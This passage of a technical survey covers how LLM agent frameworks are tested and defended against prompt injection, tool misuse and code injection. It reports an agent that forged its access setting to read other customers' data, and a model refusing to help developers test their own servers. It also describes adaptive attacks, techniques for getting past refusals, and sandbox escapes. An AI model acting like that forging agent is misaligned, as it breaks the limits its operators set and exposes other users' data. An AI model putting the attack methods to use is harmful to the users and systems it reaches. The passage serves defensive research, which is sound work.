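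A mocked reply contains only what the developer thought of. A test that uses "Paris" gets the right hotels whether the wrapper compares two values or pastes the city into a template and runs the result as Python. If the developer also mocks the database, the test is even weaker, because the component that would misread a hostile value never runs. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, warn that tests with mocks may be easier to generate automatically but less effective at validating real interactions.

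Developers also run one test with a list of valid arguments, such as "Paris", "Rome" and "Lyon". More than a quarter of the tests in both samples did this, about three times the share that earlier research found in traditional software. But these three cities all test the wrapper in the same way, while the apostrophe in "L'Aquila" would have broken the template even without an attacker. Hasan and colleagues also found negative tests in 27.4% of the framework sample and 22.9% of the application sample. These tests check error handling, such as whether the framework reports a missing city, but a hostile value that fits the schema causes no such error.

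A third approach runs the whole agent and checks whether it completed the task. *NOMOS* (2026) describes two such benchmarks, τ-bench and τ²-bench, which score customer-service agents by checking the final state of the task. If a customer asks for a room, the check might confirm that the right booking exists. That check would pass an agent that made the booking but also sent the customer list to a stranger, unless it covers outgoing data.

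In *SINGED*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how much output checks can miss. They gave agents ordinary jobs, such as redacting a document, and a choice of three programs that produced identical, correct output. One of the three also did something forbidden, such as sending data out or reading an unrelated file. When that program came first in the list, the agents ran it in 27 of 60 trials, and every output still passed. Only a separate record of what each program did revealed the difference. They also proved that when two runs have the same request, input and output, a judge who sees nothing else can only guess which one was compromised. Their experiment used counterfeit tools and no prompt injection, but the proof applies to any side effect that leaves the output unchanged.

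### Why more runs do not help much

Running the real model many times gives more variety than a mock. Suppose ordinary use triggers a fault once in a million runs. The chance that 10,000 test runs trigger it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

The developer would need about 693,000 runs for an even chance of seeing the fault, and about 3 million for a 95% chance. If 10,000 runs finish without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

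Tests with well-behaved output may be good enough for accidental faults. An assistant that handles 1,000 requests a day would hit a fault that occurs once in a million requests about once every three years. But that rate assumes ordinary customers, who produce the triggering value only by accident. An attacker chooses the input and can often read the framework's code, so they can write text aimed at that value. Their chance of success depends on how often the model follows the text. If it does so in 1% of attempts, the fault is 10,000 times more likely per attempt than in ordinary use.

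Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) write in *The Stochastic Deputy* that "passing n trials bounds a rate and not a possibility". The bound also holds only for inputs like those in the trials, so a developer who runs 10,000 harmless requests learns almost nothing about requests written to cause harm.

Even without an attacker, some faults get past tests because they depend on an unusual model reply. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,037 bug reports from Codex, Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*. They found 255 faults that appeared only after a particular model reply, such as one with an unexpected tool argument. In 108 of these, the agent produced a wrong result with no error message. Many were also hard to reproduce because the reply depended on a long conversation or on the state of the user's files. The triggering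 reply is therefore worth saving, so that a developer can replay it as a mock instead of waiting for the model to produce it again.

### How well ten agents test their model-dependent code

Model-dependent code is framework code whose data or decisions depend on what the model returns. It includes the wrapper, the parser that reads tool calls and the checks that determine whether a call may run. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) located this code in ten widely used open-source agents by tracing model output through each program. On average, it made up 22% of the lines but 32% of the branches, the alternative paths code can take at a decision.

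One of the two measures of the agents' existing tests was line coverage, the share of lines of code that run during the tests. It is a poor indicator of whether the tests would detect a mistake, because a test can run a line without checking its effect.

The second measure, the mutation score, addresses this. A program makes many copies of the code and puts one small artificial fault in each, for example by changing `==` to `!=`. These copies are called mutants. If a test passes on the original code and fails on a mutant, it has detected that fault. The mutation score is

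faults detected ÷ faults introduced.

| Agent | Line coverage, model-dependent code | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| RD-Agent | 5.39% | 3.58% |
| GPT Researcher | 10.67% | 4.47% |
| PR-Agent | 27.09% | 16.91% |
| SWE-agent | 44.81% | 24.11% |
| Browser Use | 28.30% | 25.23% |
| Aider | 53.87% | 35.10% |
| OpenHands | 54.91% | 41.66% |
| OpenClaw | 56.73% | 53.18% |
| Roo Code | 68.14% | 60.86% |
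| Kimi Code | 92.83% | 70.94% |
| Average | 44.27% | 33.60% |

The agents vary widely around this average, which counts each one equally. RD-Agent, which automates data-driven research, has almost no tests of this code, while Kimi Code, a coding agent, has tests that run nearly all of it. Xiong and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's coverage to its reusable test helpers, which build realistic model replies and sequences of tool calls. Across the ten agents, about 38% of the artificial faults were in code that no test ran. For another 26%, tests ran the faulty code and still passed.

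Suppose a mutant of the function that keeps the hotel's exports in one folder never raises the "outside the exports folder" error. A test that saves an ordinary confirmation passes on both the original and the mutant, so it misses the fault. A test that supplies a location outside the folder and expects an error detects it.

Xiong and colleagues also sampled 700 decisions in the model-dependent code and checked whether the tests had exercised every outcome. The tests exercised every outcome for 26% of the decisions and none for half of them. Full coverage was more common for decisions about handling tool actions (38%) and for policy checks (50%, though the sample had only 30) than for decisions that coordinate the agent's steps (14%). Tool handling is probably better covered because tool calls have explicit schemas, so developers can easily write valid examples.

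This is mildly good news for security, because tool-action and policy checks are often the last code to run before the tool. But Xiong and colleagues point out that a test can reach both outcomes of a policy check by mocking the policy, first to allow the action and then to block it. Such a test confirms that the framework enforces the policy's decisions, but not that the policy blocks the right actions.

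### Higher coverage with valid replies

Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester to improve test coverage of model-dependent code. It uses a language model to write the tests, and in two hours per agent it raised line coverage of that code by an average of 26 percentage points. It also found 122 real faults, of which 88 were previously unknown and one has received a CVE number.

HarnessTester works well because it builds "contract-faithful" replies, which have the fields, types and order of messages that the framework expects. A malformed reply would not get past the parser to the code behind it. But a contract that requires `city` to be a string accepts "Paris", which is enough to run every line of a wrapper that pastes the city into a template. Higher coverage alone would not supply the hostile values that expose an injection flaw.

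A high mutation score has a similar limit. Mutation tools alter existing code, so they cannot reveal a missing check. Semantic Kernel's download function had no path check to alter, so its tests could have detected every artificial fault without revealing that the model could write anywhere on the host.

### What 157 projects show in their repositories

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects with at least 100 GitHub stars each, as they stood in May 2026. A project could have several kinds of test.

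| Kind of test in the repository | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team-like tests | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt injection, jailbreak or similar adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% |

The second row includes some useful work, such as Browser Use's tests that its agent cannot open forbidden websites and Gemini-CLI's tests that its agent avoids destructive shell commands. The last row is the most worrying. Dai and colleagues identified 45 projects in which untrusted text could influence a later action, such as a command or a file change, and report that 97.8% of them (44 of 45) had no prompt injection or adversarial tests.

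Controls were much more common than adversarial tests. Of the 148 projects whose agents could run commands, 137 (92.6%) had some form of approval or authorisation and 103 (69.6%) had a sandbox or similar isolation. Of the 153 projects whose agents could access files, 107 had isolation for that access.

These figures are based only on what is visible in the repositories, so they may overstate or understate how well projects are protected. A sandbox setting in the code may be off by default, or the sandbox may have a flaw. An approval step may cover only one of several routes to the same action, as in AutoGen Studio, where the general login check skipped MCP requests. On the other hand, a company may keep adversarial tests private or add protections in its hosted service. Dai and colleagues did not measure how consistently different reviewers would have classified the same project, so small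 differences between categories mean little. The difference between 137 projects with conventional tests and 8 with adversarial ones is too large for inconsistent classification to explain.

### Why fixed attack sets also mislead

A developer who wants to add adversarial tests can start with a published collection such as AgentDojo, which pairs ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals. It checks the agent's environment to see whether the attacker succeeded, which makes it a better test than measuring task success alone. The tests are also repeatable, so a developer can see whether a new version has become easier to attack.

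AgentDojo's standard attacks use fixed wording, so a defence can learn to recognise those sentences and still miss an attack phrased differently. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker can change the text in response to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

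*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) later found the same problem with a much weaker attacker. It tested ten defences against an automated attacker that learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. On an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that agent, but the adaptive attacker got past all of them except Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls. GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model, so the 28.0% rate is weak evidence about current products. The comparison between fixed and adaptive attacks is still informative because both tests used the same model and defence.

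Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the action open, for example by asking the agent to do whatever a message says. A test set of precise requests will therefore underestimate the risk to users who give such open-ended instructions.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a larger gap on another small model, Qwen3-4B. Defences that blocked most fixed attacks let through up to 50.0% of adaptive ones. But the fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks were tested on 40 cases from a subset described as vulnerable. That selection may explain some of the gap.

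An adaptive test can also miss vulnerabilities because its attacker is too weak. In *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist prompt injection, an automated attacker made no progress against most combinations of model and defence. The paper still limits its claims to fixed attacks, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for defences that check an agent's actions from outside the model. The attacker would be given the policy in advance, and the test would also measure how much useful work the agent still completes and how often it asks the user for approval. Without these two measurements, a defence that blocked every action, or asked the user to approve every one, would get an excellent score.

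### Negative tests

Adaptive attacks test whether an attacker can make the model produce hostile output. The wrapper's developer can skip that step and supply the hostile output directly. A useful negative test asserts that a forbidden effect never occurs, whatever the model returns, so its result does not depend on which model the agent uses. Baig and colleagues' threat model likewise gives the attacker complete control of the agent's behaviour and still requires the data to stay protected.

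Mocks are well suited to testing for these failures because the developer can keep the valid structure that the framework expects and change the value inside it. To observe the real effect, the test should run the actual wrapper and the actual database, shell or file system in an isolated environment.

| Operation | Forbidden effect | What the test observes |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a filter | The filter calls a function outside the allowlist | Whether a harmless marker function ran |
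| Querying bookings | Another customer's data affects the answer | Whether the answer changes when that data changes |
| Searching reviews | The tool starts any program except `grep` | Which programs started |
| Saving a confirmation | A file changes outside the exports folder | Which files changed |
| Fetching a web page | The server contacts an internal address | Whether a test server at that address received a request |

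The test below runs each query as Ana, changes the price of Ben's booking, and runs the query again. `db` is a helper connected to a test database.

```python
QUERIES = [
    "SELECT SUM(price) FROM bookings",
    "SELECT * FROM bookings",
]

@pytest.mark.parametrize("sql", QUERIES)
def test_ben_never_affects_ana(db, sql):
    db.set_price(booking=103, price=310)
    first = db.run_as("ana", sql)
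    db.set_price(booking=103, price=999)
    second = db.run_as("ana", sql)
    assert first == second
```

With the row-level rule, the sum is 420 both times and the test passes. If the rule is removed, the sum rises from 730 to 1,419 and the test fails. Searching the answer for Ben's name would have missed this leak, because a total contains no names. A fuller test would also add and delete bookings, since changing a price does not affect a query that only counts rows.

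Switching off the rule is also a good way to check that the test works. Dai and colleagues recommend tests that fail when someone removes the required approval, sandbox or other control. This is mutation testing with a fault the developer has chosen. The developer also needs an ordinary test to confirm that Ana still gets 420, because a wrapper that refused every query would pass the negative test.

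A test should check the effect of an attack, not the route an attacker is expected to take. Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials on a service that holds data for several customers. In one version, the agent named a customer in its tool call, and the service checked that the agent's credentials covered that customer. The credentials covered more customers than the task required. In 41 trials with a plausible pretext, the agent requested data outside the task 26 times, and the service supplied it every time. The check worked as designed, so a test of it would have passed.

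Baig and colleagues then removed the customer's name from the tool call, so that no valid call could request another customer's data. In 12 of 56 trials, the agent got around this by forging the setting that determined which customers it could see. A test that examined only the tool's arguments would have missed the forgery, but a test of the returned rows would have caught it.

A fault that HarnessTester found in Browser Use shows the same thing in a released product. Browser Use removes passwords and other secrets before it saves an agent's history. HarnessTester generated a test that placed a made-up secret in a list inside another list, saved the history, and asserted that the secret was absent from the file. The test failed because the code that removed secrets did not process nested lists. Dai and colleagues had found that Browser Use already tested for secrets in the results of actions,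 but this secret leaked through the saved history. The developers have since fixed the fault.

No test can try everything a model might return, so a guarantee that holds whatever the model returns has to rest partly on a design simple enough to reason about. For example, *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a gate that allows a tool only if its name exactly matches one on an allowlist. Its test checks that the gate denies an unlisted tool before any network call. The paper also uses a model to invent names that might get past the gate, and it describes a pass as full coverage. That conclusion follows from the exact match, which treats all unlisted names alike, rather than from the number of names the model tried. The same number of failed attempts against a blocklist would be much weaker evidence.

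Some actions are harmful only in certain contexts. Ana may cancel her own booking, so the developer cannot write a test that forbids all cancellations. If the hotel requires her to confirm each cancellation on a separate screen, the developer can test that no booking is cancelled without that confirmation, even when the model's output includes a claim that she has already given it.

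## Automated searches for unsafe paths from model to tool

A developer can write negative tests by hand for one wrapper, but not for the tens of thousands of agents and MCP servers on GitHub. Since 2024, researchers have automated the search for unsafe paths from model to tool with two older methods, taint analysis and fuzzing. They have confirmed hundreds of flaws, although they disagree about what counts as a flaw.

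### Taint analysis and fuzzing

Taint analysis checks whether untrusted data can travel from a source, where it enters a program, to a sink without adequate validation. In the hotel agent, the source is the `city` argument and the sink is the evaluator that ran the search filter. The analysis usually examines the code without running it. It marks `city` and every variable that receives a value from it as tainted, then reports a path if a tainted variable reaches the evaluator.

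Some of the paths the analysis reports are false alarms, because it may not recognise that a check on the path is strict enough or that the program never takes that path. Agents are harder to analyse than most programs because the framework often looks up a tool by name while running, after the model has chosen one. Linking the lookup to every tool that might match will produce reports of paths that do not exist, but linking it to too few will miss real ones.

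Fuzzing runs a program on many varied inputs and watches for a particular effect. Directed fuzzing aims at a chosen sink and favours inputs that came closer to it in earlier runs. A harmless test value that reaches the sink shows that the path exists, but the path may exist even if no value gets there, because the fuzzer may not have tried the right input. Traditional fuzzers change individual characters, which seldom turns a request for a hotel into one that needs a different tool. Testing an agent is also slow and costs money, because every attempt requires at least one model call.

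Most of the newer tools therefore use taint analysis to choose targets, then have a language model write and revise requests aimed at them.

### From possible paths to confirmed flaws

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) began this line of research with a tool called LLMSmith. The tool looks for chains of calls from a framework's public functions to one that runs code, then uses prepared prompts to verify the chains. It found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks.

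Even when a chain of calls connects two functions, an attacker's text may not pass from one to the other. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reran LLMSmith on 20 popular open-source agents and got 10 real flaws and 332 false alarms. In some false alarms, users couldn't control the value that reached the sink. In others, LLMSmith linked the wrong functions because it matched them by name, or it missed a check that the developer had written.

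The second team's tool, AgentFuzz, adds directed fuzzing. It found 828 calls to sinks in the same 20 agents and spent up to five minutes on each. It reported a flaw only when a harmless test value reached the sink. All 34 reported flaws were real; they affected 14 agents and have led to 23 CVE entries. The researchers then substituted harmful values by hand, and all 34 flaws remained exploitable. For 14 of them, they first had to get past the model's refusals or the developer's prompt rules, and for five they had to escape a sandbox.

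To see what AgentFuzz had missed, the researchers inspected 83 of the calls it had not flagged. Users could not control the value in 78 of them, and strict checks protected four. The last was a real flaw: the agent stored the attacker's text during one request and used it in the next. If the same rate held for all the unflagged calls, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws, though one case is not enough for a reliable estimate.

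*TaintP2X*, by He, Wang and colleagues, skipped the fuzzing and so could cover far more projects. The tool analysed 4,772 repositories with at least 50 GitHub stars each. It treats the model's output as the source, traces it to 236 sink functions, and then asks a language model whether outsiders can influence the prompt and whether any checks along the path are adequate. This review cut false alarms from 168 to 36, but it also cut real findings from 95 to 78. The paper counts only four of the 17 lost findings as missed.

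TaintP2X reported 101 paths in 75 projects, 74 of them leading to code or command execution. The researchers submitted 40 reports to developers, who confirmed seven and fixed five. Unanswered reports may still be correct, but only those seven have outside confirmation.

Of 35 known flaws, TaintP2X found 27, LLMSmith 17 and AgentFuzz 7. Most of the difference comes from what each tool can analyse. AgentFuzz could run on only 12 of the 35 cases. LLMSmith was built to find code injection flaws, and it found 17 of the 22 in the set, while TaintP2X found 18.

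### Reaching a sink is not yet a vulnerability

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) argues that finding a sink, such as a call that runs a shell command, should start an analysis rather than settle whether a tool is unsafe. Its example is three tools that all run a shell command. One passes the model's argument straight to the shell, another replaces the argument with a fixed value, and a third checks it against an allowlist. A search that looks only for the command would treat all three alike.

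Cui scanned 67 agent repositories and found 23,866 sensitive operations, such as running a command or writing a file. The analysis found evidence that outside input might influence 41% of them, and it found a possible safeguard for 13%. Neither figure measures how many operations are unsafe, because the analysis follows data only locally and cannot tell whether a safeguard works.

Cui then reproduced 22 behaviours in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another was awaiting disclosure. The other 20 did not qualify as vulnerabilities because of safeguards or limits on use, which shows that a real path can be harmless. Cui selected these cases for testing, so one in 22 is not an estimate of how often a path is dangerous.

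### Flaws that need several tools

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step makes sense for the task, but together they let a stranger's text run as code, and testing each tool separately would miss this.

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) searched for such combinations in 20 open-source agents with 998 tools. It starts from tools that contain a sink and works backwards to the tools that could supply their input, directly or through a shared file or database record. It found 2,388 candidate chains and produced requests that reliably made the agent follow 2,213 of them. Using checks suited to each sink to detect the unsafe effect, it confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the 20 agents, 302 of which needed more than one tool.

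The models' own safeguards stopped many of the first attempts. Initially, 18.2% of test inputs triggered the unsafe effect, but the rate rose to 88.6% when ChainFuzzer revised the inputs in response to each result. A developer who sees a model refuse one hostile input has therefore learned little about the security of the model's tools.

The count of 365 depends on treating these chains as flaws. In the patch example, the last tool is supposed to run files. The flaw is that a downloaded file can reach it without the user's informed approval, not a bug in any single function.

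### VIPER-MCP's scan of 39,884 repositories

Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, carried out the largest of these searches. They collected 47,647 public repositories related to MCP, removed clients, documentation and copies, and kept 39,884 servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. They looked for command injection, server-side request forgery and path traversal. VIPER-MCP works in four steps:

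1. Taint analysis traces each tool's parameters to a list of 367 sink functions.
2. A second analysis identifies which tool contains each path, since an agent can reach the sink only by calling that tool.
3. A language model writes requests intended to make an agent call the tool, and an agent carries them out on a running copy of the server. Monitoring code records what reaches each sink.
4. VIPER-MCP scores each attempt and revises the request, either to make the agent choose the right tool or to change the value it passes.

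In the main scan, a flaw counted as confirmed only if the agent called the intended tool, the attacker's value reached the sink and the operation had an observable effect. VIPER-MCP confirmed 106 new vulnerabilities by this standard, and 67 had received CVE numbers when the paper appeared.

Repeated attempts mattered because agents often changed a hostile value into an ordinary one before calling the tool. In the two cases the paper describes in detail, the full effect appeared only after five rounds in one and eight in the other. In both, the server's code was vulnerable from the start, but the agent's changes to the input had hidden the vulnerability.

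Sun and colleagues also compared VIPER-MCP with two existing scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 that two experts had judged free of such flaws.

| Scanner | How it works | False alarms among 130 safe servers | Missed among 130 vulnerable servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | Models probe the running server | 56 (43.1%) | 83 (63.8%) |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | Checks descriptions and settings, partly with a model | 32 (24.6%) | 95 (73.1%) |
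| VIPER-MCP | Analyses code, then tests each path | 0 (0%) | 10 (7.7%) |

VIPER-MCP's miss rate is misleadingly low because VIPER-MCP itself had discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. The other 63 came from public CVE entries. Sun and colleagues attribute the ten misses to flaw types that VIPER-MCP does not search for, such as SQL injection, so it must have missed 10 of the 63 found by others, or about 16%. That is still a good result, but the published totals do not show how the other two scanners did on the same 63.

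The false alarm rate is more convincing, since VIPER-MCP has to trigger a path before reporting it. It raised no false alarms among 130 servers, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3% at 95% confidence. The comparison with Cisco's scanner is less direct because that scanner evaluates tools largely by their descriptions. It therefore flags powerful tools as risky even when their code is sound, and it cannot detect faults in the code.

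The results also depend on the language models used. In the comparison, which used GPT-5.4, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in 120 of the 130 vulnerable servers. In a separate test with five smaller or older models, the best combination triggered flaws in 88. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and judged the test requests, the total never exceeded two, because the model refused to help. Such refusals, meant to prevent misuse, can also stop developers from testing their own servers.

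### Why 0.27% is not the share of unsafe servers

Dividing the 106 new flaws by the 39,884 repositories gives 0.27 flaws per 100 repositories, not the percentage of servers that are vulnerable. One server can have several flaws, and the count leaves out vulnerabilities that were already public.

A server with no confirmed flaw may still be unsafe. VIPER-MCP searched for three types of fault and did not examine login checks, deployment settings or permissions. It also needs to start each server in isolation, which fails if the server depends on an outside service that is unavailable. Its 16% miss rate comes from a test that used only servers the researchers could run. Correcting for that rate would raise the flaw count from 106 to about 126, but this leaves out flaws in the servers they could not run, which nobody has measured.

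The scan shows that ordinary injection flaws exist in public MCP servers and that an agent can trigger them. It does not show what share of the servers in use are unsafe, because it covered 39,884 public repositories and counted an abandoned experiment the same as a server that thousands of people rely on. Estimating that share would require a random sample of servers in use and a full audit of each.

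### Instructions from installed skills

A skill is a package of instructions, code and other files that a user installs to help an agent with a particular kind of task. The framework loads the instructions when a task needs them. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) studied what a malicious skill author could do. This attacker has an advantage over an attacker who writes a hotel review, because the framework tells the model to follow the skill.

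The tool TrustProbe examined 11 open-source agents and found 1,566 possible paths from a skill to a sink. It then wrote skills containing a unique marker and ran them. A path counted as a confirmed flaw if the marker appeared in the sink's arguments, the program had followed the predicted path, and the researchers separately observed a harmful effect, such as a request arriving at a test server. Runs reached the code on 1,150 paths, but only 104 met all three conditions. Of these, 49 allowed command injection and 49 let the attacker read or change files.

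The main tests ran without asking the user for approval. Eight of the agents had configurable approval controls and accounted for 89 of the flaws. With the strictest usable settings, 31 of those 89 could still be exploited. Some routes to an operation bypassed the approval policy, and some policies did not cover the operation.

TrustProbe also tested 633 real skills from public collections and official repositories. In 25.1% of 2,963 runs, content from the skill travelled along one of the vulnerable paths. A harmless skill that supplies a file name or command uses the same path that an attacker would, so this figure does not measure how many skills are malicious.

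When the researchers gave an agent the same instructions as an ordinary message, only 33 of the 104 flaws reappeared. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of installing a skill, because all 104 had already worked at least once as skills, and the researchers compared the new runs with those successes instead of running the skills again.

The older tools did poorly on these agents. On the four agents written in Python, LLMSmith found five of the 20 flaws that TrustProbe had confirmed and raised 328 false alarms. AgentFuzz found none in 57 hours. TrustProbe's perfect score in this comparison is uninformative because the 20 flaws were its own findings. AgentFuzz was also at a disadvantage because it writes user requests, not skills. Its failure still shows that a search designed for one way text can enter an agent can miss flaws that depend on another.

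### What the searches cannot see

VIPER-MCP excludes tools meant to run commands, which avoids the dispute over intended behaviour that led to the withdrawal of Open WebUI's CVE entry. But an agent with a shell tool could then pass the search even if a stranger can choose the command by sending an email. TrustProbe includes such tools, and its main example is a skill that supplies a command to an agent's own shell tool. We therefore cannot tell from the two searches' totals whether MCP servers or skills are more dangerous.

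**Sinks missing from the list.** According to Wang and colleagues, LLMSmith recognises only `eval`, `exec` and `subprocess.run` as sinks. In the 35-flaw comparison, it found the original flaw in LangChain's math chain but missed the later one, which went through NumExpr. TaintP2X found both. A longer list helps, but someone still has to notice that a library function runs its input as code. Some harmful effects don't involve a dangerous function. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes a separate search for flaws that let a request make an agent exhaust its resources, which found 36 in 16 of 20 agents.

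Taint analysis also cannot recognise a confused deputy, an agent that makes a well-formed call on an attacker's behalf, such as cancelling Ana's booking because of a hotel review. Adding the cancellation function to the list of sinks would also flag every legitimate cancellation, because the code does not record whether Ana wanted to cancel.

### How much research covers the action layer

Hossain and colleagues selected 85 papers from 743 records. Only four dealt with the action layer, far fewer than dealt with attacks on the model's input. Three papers covered code injection and two covered sandbox escapes. Hossain and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to convenience. A researcher can test prompt injection through a model's public interface, but studying code injection requires a working agent with realistic tools.

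The review covers work up to December 2025, so it leaves out the automated searches published in 2026. Its keywords also centred on agents, so it may have missed papers that describe the same systems as "LLM-integrated applications". The field has probably grown since, but the review suggests that defences are less developed than attacks. It counted 47 papers about attacks and 12 about defences, and found no method designed specifically to detect a sandbox escape.

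## Defences between the model and the tool

Repairing unsafe paths one at a time leaves undiscovered ones open. Developers can also put ordinary code between the model and its tools to limit what any path can do. They can compare such limits by assuming that the attacker writes every tool call and asking what harm remains possible. Under that assumption, a rule in the prompt guarantees nothing, but a tool that can only list a customer's own bookings still can't change them or reveal another customer's.

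### Narrow tools

A narrow tool performs one fixed operation, for which the model supplies a few typed values. The hotel company's assistant might begin with a broad tool that runs any SQL the model writes:

```python
def run_sql(statement: str):
    return db.execute(statement)
```

If the bookings table also records arrival dates, a narrow replacement could list the signed-in customer's bookings between two dates:

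```python
def list_bookings(session, after: date, before: date):
    return db.execute(
        """SELECT booking, hotel, price FROM bookings
           WHERE customer = ? AND arrival BETWEEN ? AND ?
           ORDER BY arrival LIMIT 50""",
        (session.customer, after, before),
    )
```

The tool schema shows the model only `after` and `before`, and the wrapper fills in `session` from Ana's sign-in. An attacker who controls the model's output can choose only the two dates, so the worst result is that Ana sees the wrong selection of her own bookings. The model cannot reach Ben's bookings or call a database function. Every query has the same structure, so the developer can measure in advance how many resources it uses.

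Replacing `run_sql` with fixed tools such as `list_bookings` makes the agent less flexible, which is a good trade for a customer assistant but a poor one for an analyst. If Ana asks which city she spends most in, the model could have written a query for that with `run_sql`. With `list_bookings`, it has to work out the answer from the returned rows, which fails if there are more than 50, and a question about room types needs a new tool. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes the same tradeoff for an assistant that organises files, where fixed commands make the assistant safe but move most of the work to the developer and lose much of the benefit of a model that can search by meaning.

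Narrow tools can also be unsafe in combination. If the assistant has a second tool that emails any address, an attacker who controls the model's output can list Ana's bookings and send them to a stranger. The developer could also restrict that tool to the address on Ana's account. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that each tool declare its scope, side effects and risk level, and that an agent receive only the tools its current task needs.

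### Checking arguments as well as names

Limiting a model to the right tools for a task is not enough if it can pass them any arguments. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) used 13 tasks and 12 tools to compare four monitors, each written in ordinary code that allows or blocks each tool call. The simplest checked tool names against an allowlist. Two others also checked arguments, one naively and one thoroughly. The strictest tied permissions to what the user had asked for and stopped confidential data from leaving.

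The researchers first counted how many of 33 working attack variants each monitor would let through. They then simulated a model that obeys the attacker every time and tries every variant.

| Monitor | Variants let through, of 33 | Attacks with any unauthorised action | Attacks with a severe action | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Allowlist of tool names | 27 | 92% | 62% | 98% |
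| Naive argument checks | 18 | 92% | 62% | 96% |
| Thorough argument checks | 6 | 62% | 8% | 98% |
| Permissions tied to the task | 1 | 23% | 0% | 98% |

With 13 tasks, 23% is three tasks and 92% is twelve, so the figures are coarse, but the ranking of the defences is still informative. Naive checks blocked more variants than the allowlist but did no better against an attacker who kept trying, because such an attacker needs only one variant that works. The attacks that got past the strictest monitor put false content in places where the agent was allowed to write. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that more argument checking cannot stop these attacks.

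They also tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attacks each. Behind the strictest monitor, the 1.5B model attempted the attacker's call in 64% of the attacks, and the monitor let the call through in 1.3% of the attacks. For the 7B model, the figures were 84% and 7.7%.

### Parsing output into a small language

When a task needs more than a few values, the developer can define a small language for it. The model writes an expression, a parser accepts it only if it fits a short grammar, and the developer's code carries out each permitted construct. For a hotel search, the grammar might allow comparisons on city, price and rating, joined by "and" or "or". Semantic Kernel's four-layer fix applied the same idea to a subset of Python.

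The parser rejects every operation the grammar has no rule for. It does not reject a permitted expression that serves the attacker, such as a filter that hides every hotel except one. It also does not restrict whose data an expression may access, and a long enough expression can still be slow to run. Each construct the developer adds makes the language more useful but harder to review.

### Permissions tied to the user

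Tools that open calendars, files and mailboxes should act with the signed-in user's permissions, just as row-level rules limit a database query to the rows that user may see. If the assistant opens the calendar with Ana's credentials, no prompt can make it show entries that only Ben may see.

Giving an agent only its user's own access stops one user from reaching another's data, but an attacker can still trick the agent into misusing that access (the confused deputy problem). *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes a booking assistant with this weakness. Limiting the assistant to the user's access should not make it less useful, but a prompt injection planted in a hotel's description still works.

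### Sandboxes

When a task needs free-form code, the developer can run it in a sandbox. A sandbox for a table agent might contain Python and a copy of one table, with limits on memory and time and no credentials or network connection. Hostile code can then damage only the copy.

The code can still put anything from that table into its answer or its charts, so the sandbox limits the leak to whatever data the developer copied in. Each exception to the sandbox increases what can leak. A coding agent often needs network access to download packages, and an allowlist of sites is safer than an open connection but blocks some legitimate work. Functions that move data across the boundary run outside the sandbox, as Semantic Kernel's download function did. Dai and colleagues found isolation in most command-running projects, but how well it protects them depends on the exceptions they allow.

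### Human approval

The framework can also pause and ask a person to review a tool call. *LivePI* (2026) describes a policy layer that allows a call, blocks it or sends it for review, depending on the arguments, the estimated cost and whether the session has already read untrusted text. For sensitive tools, a preview helps the reviewer judge the call's effect, and an undo option limits the damage from a mistake.

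Approval works when the reviewer can recognise a harmful action and does not see too many requests. Ana can judge "Cancel booking 102, Casa Verde?" but probably not a shell command. People who approve dozens of harmless requests a day tend to stop reading them, which researchers call confirmation fatigue.

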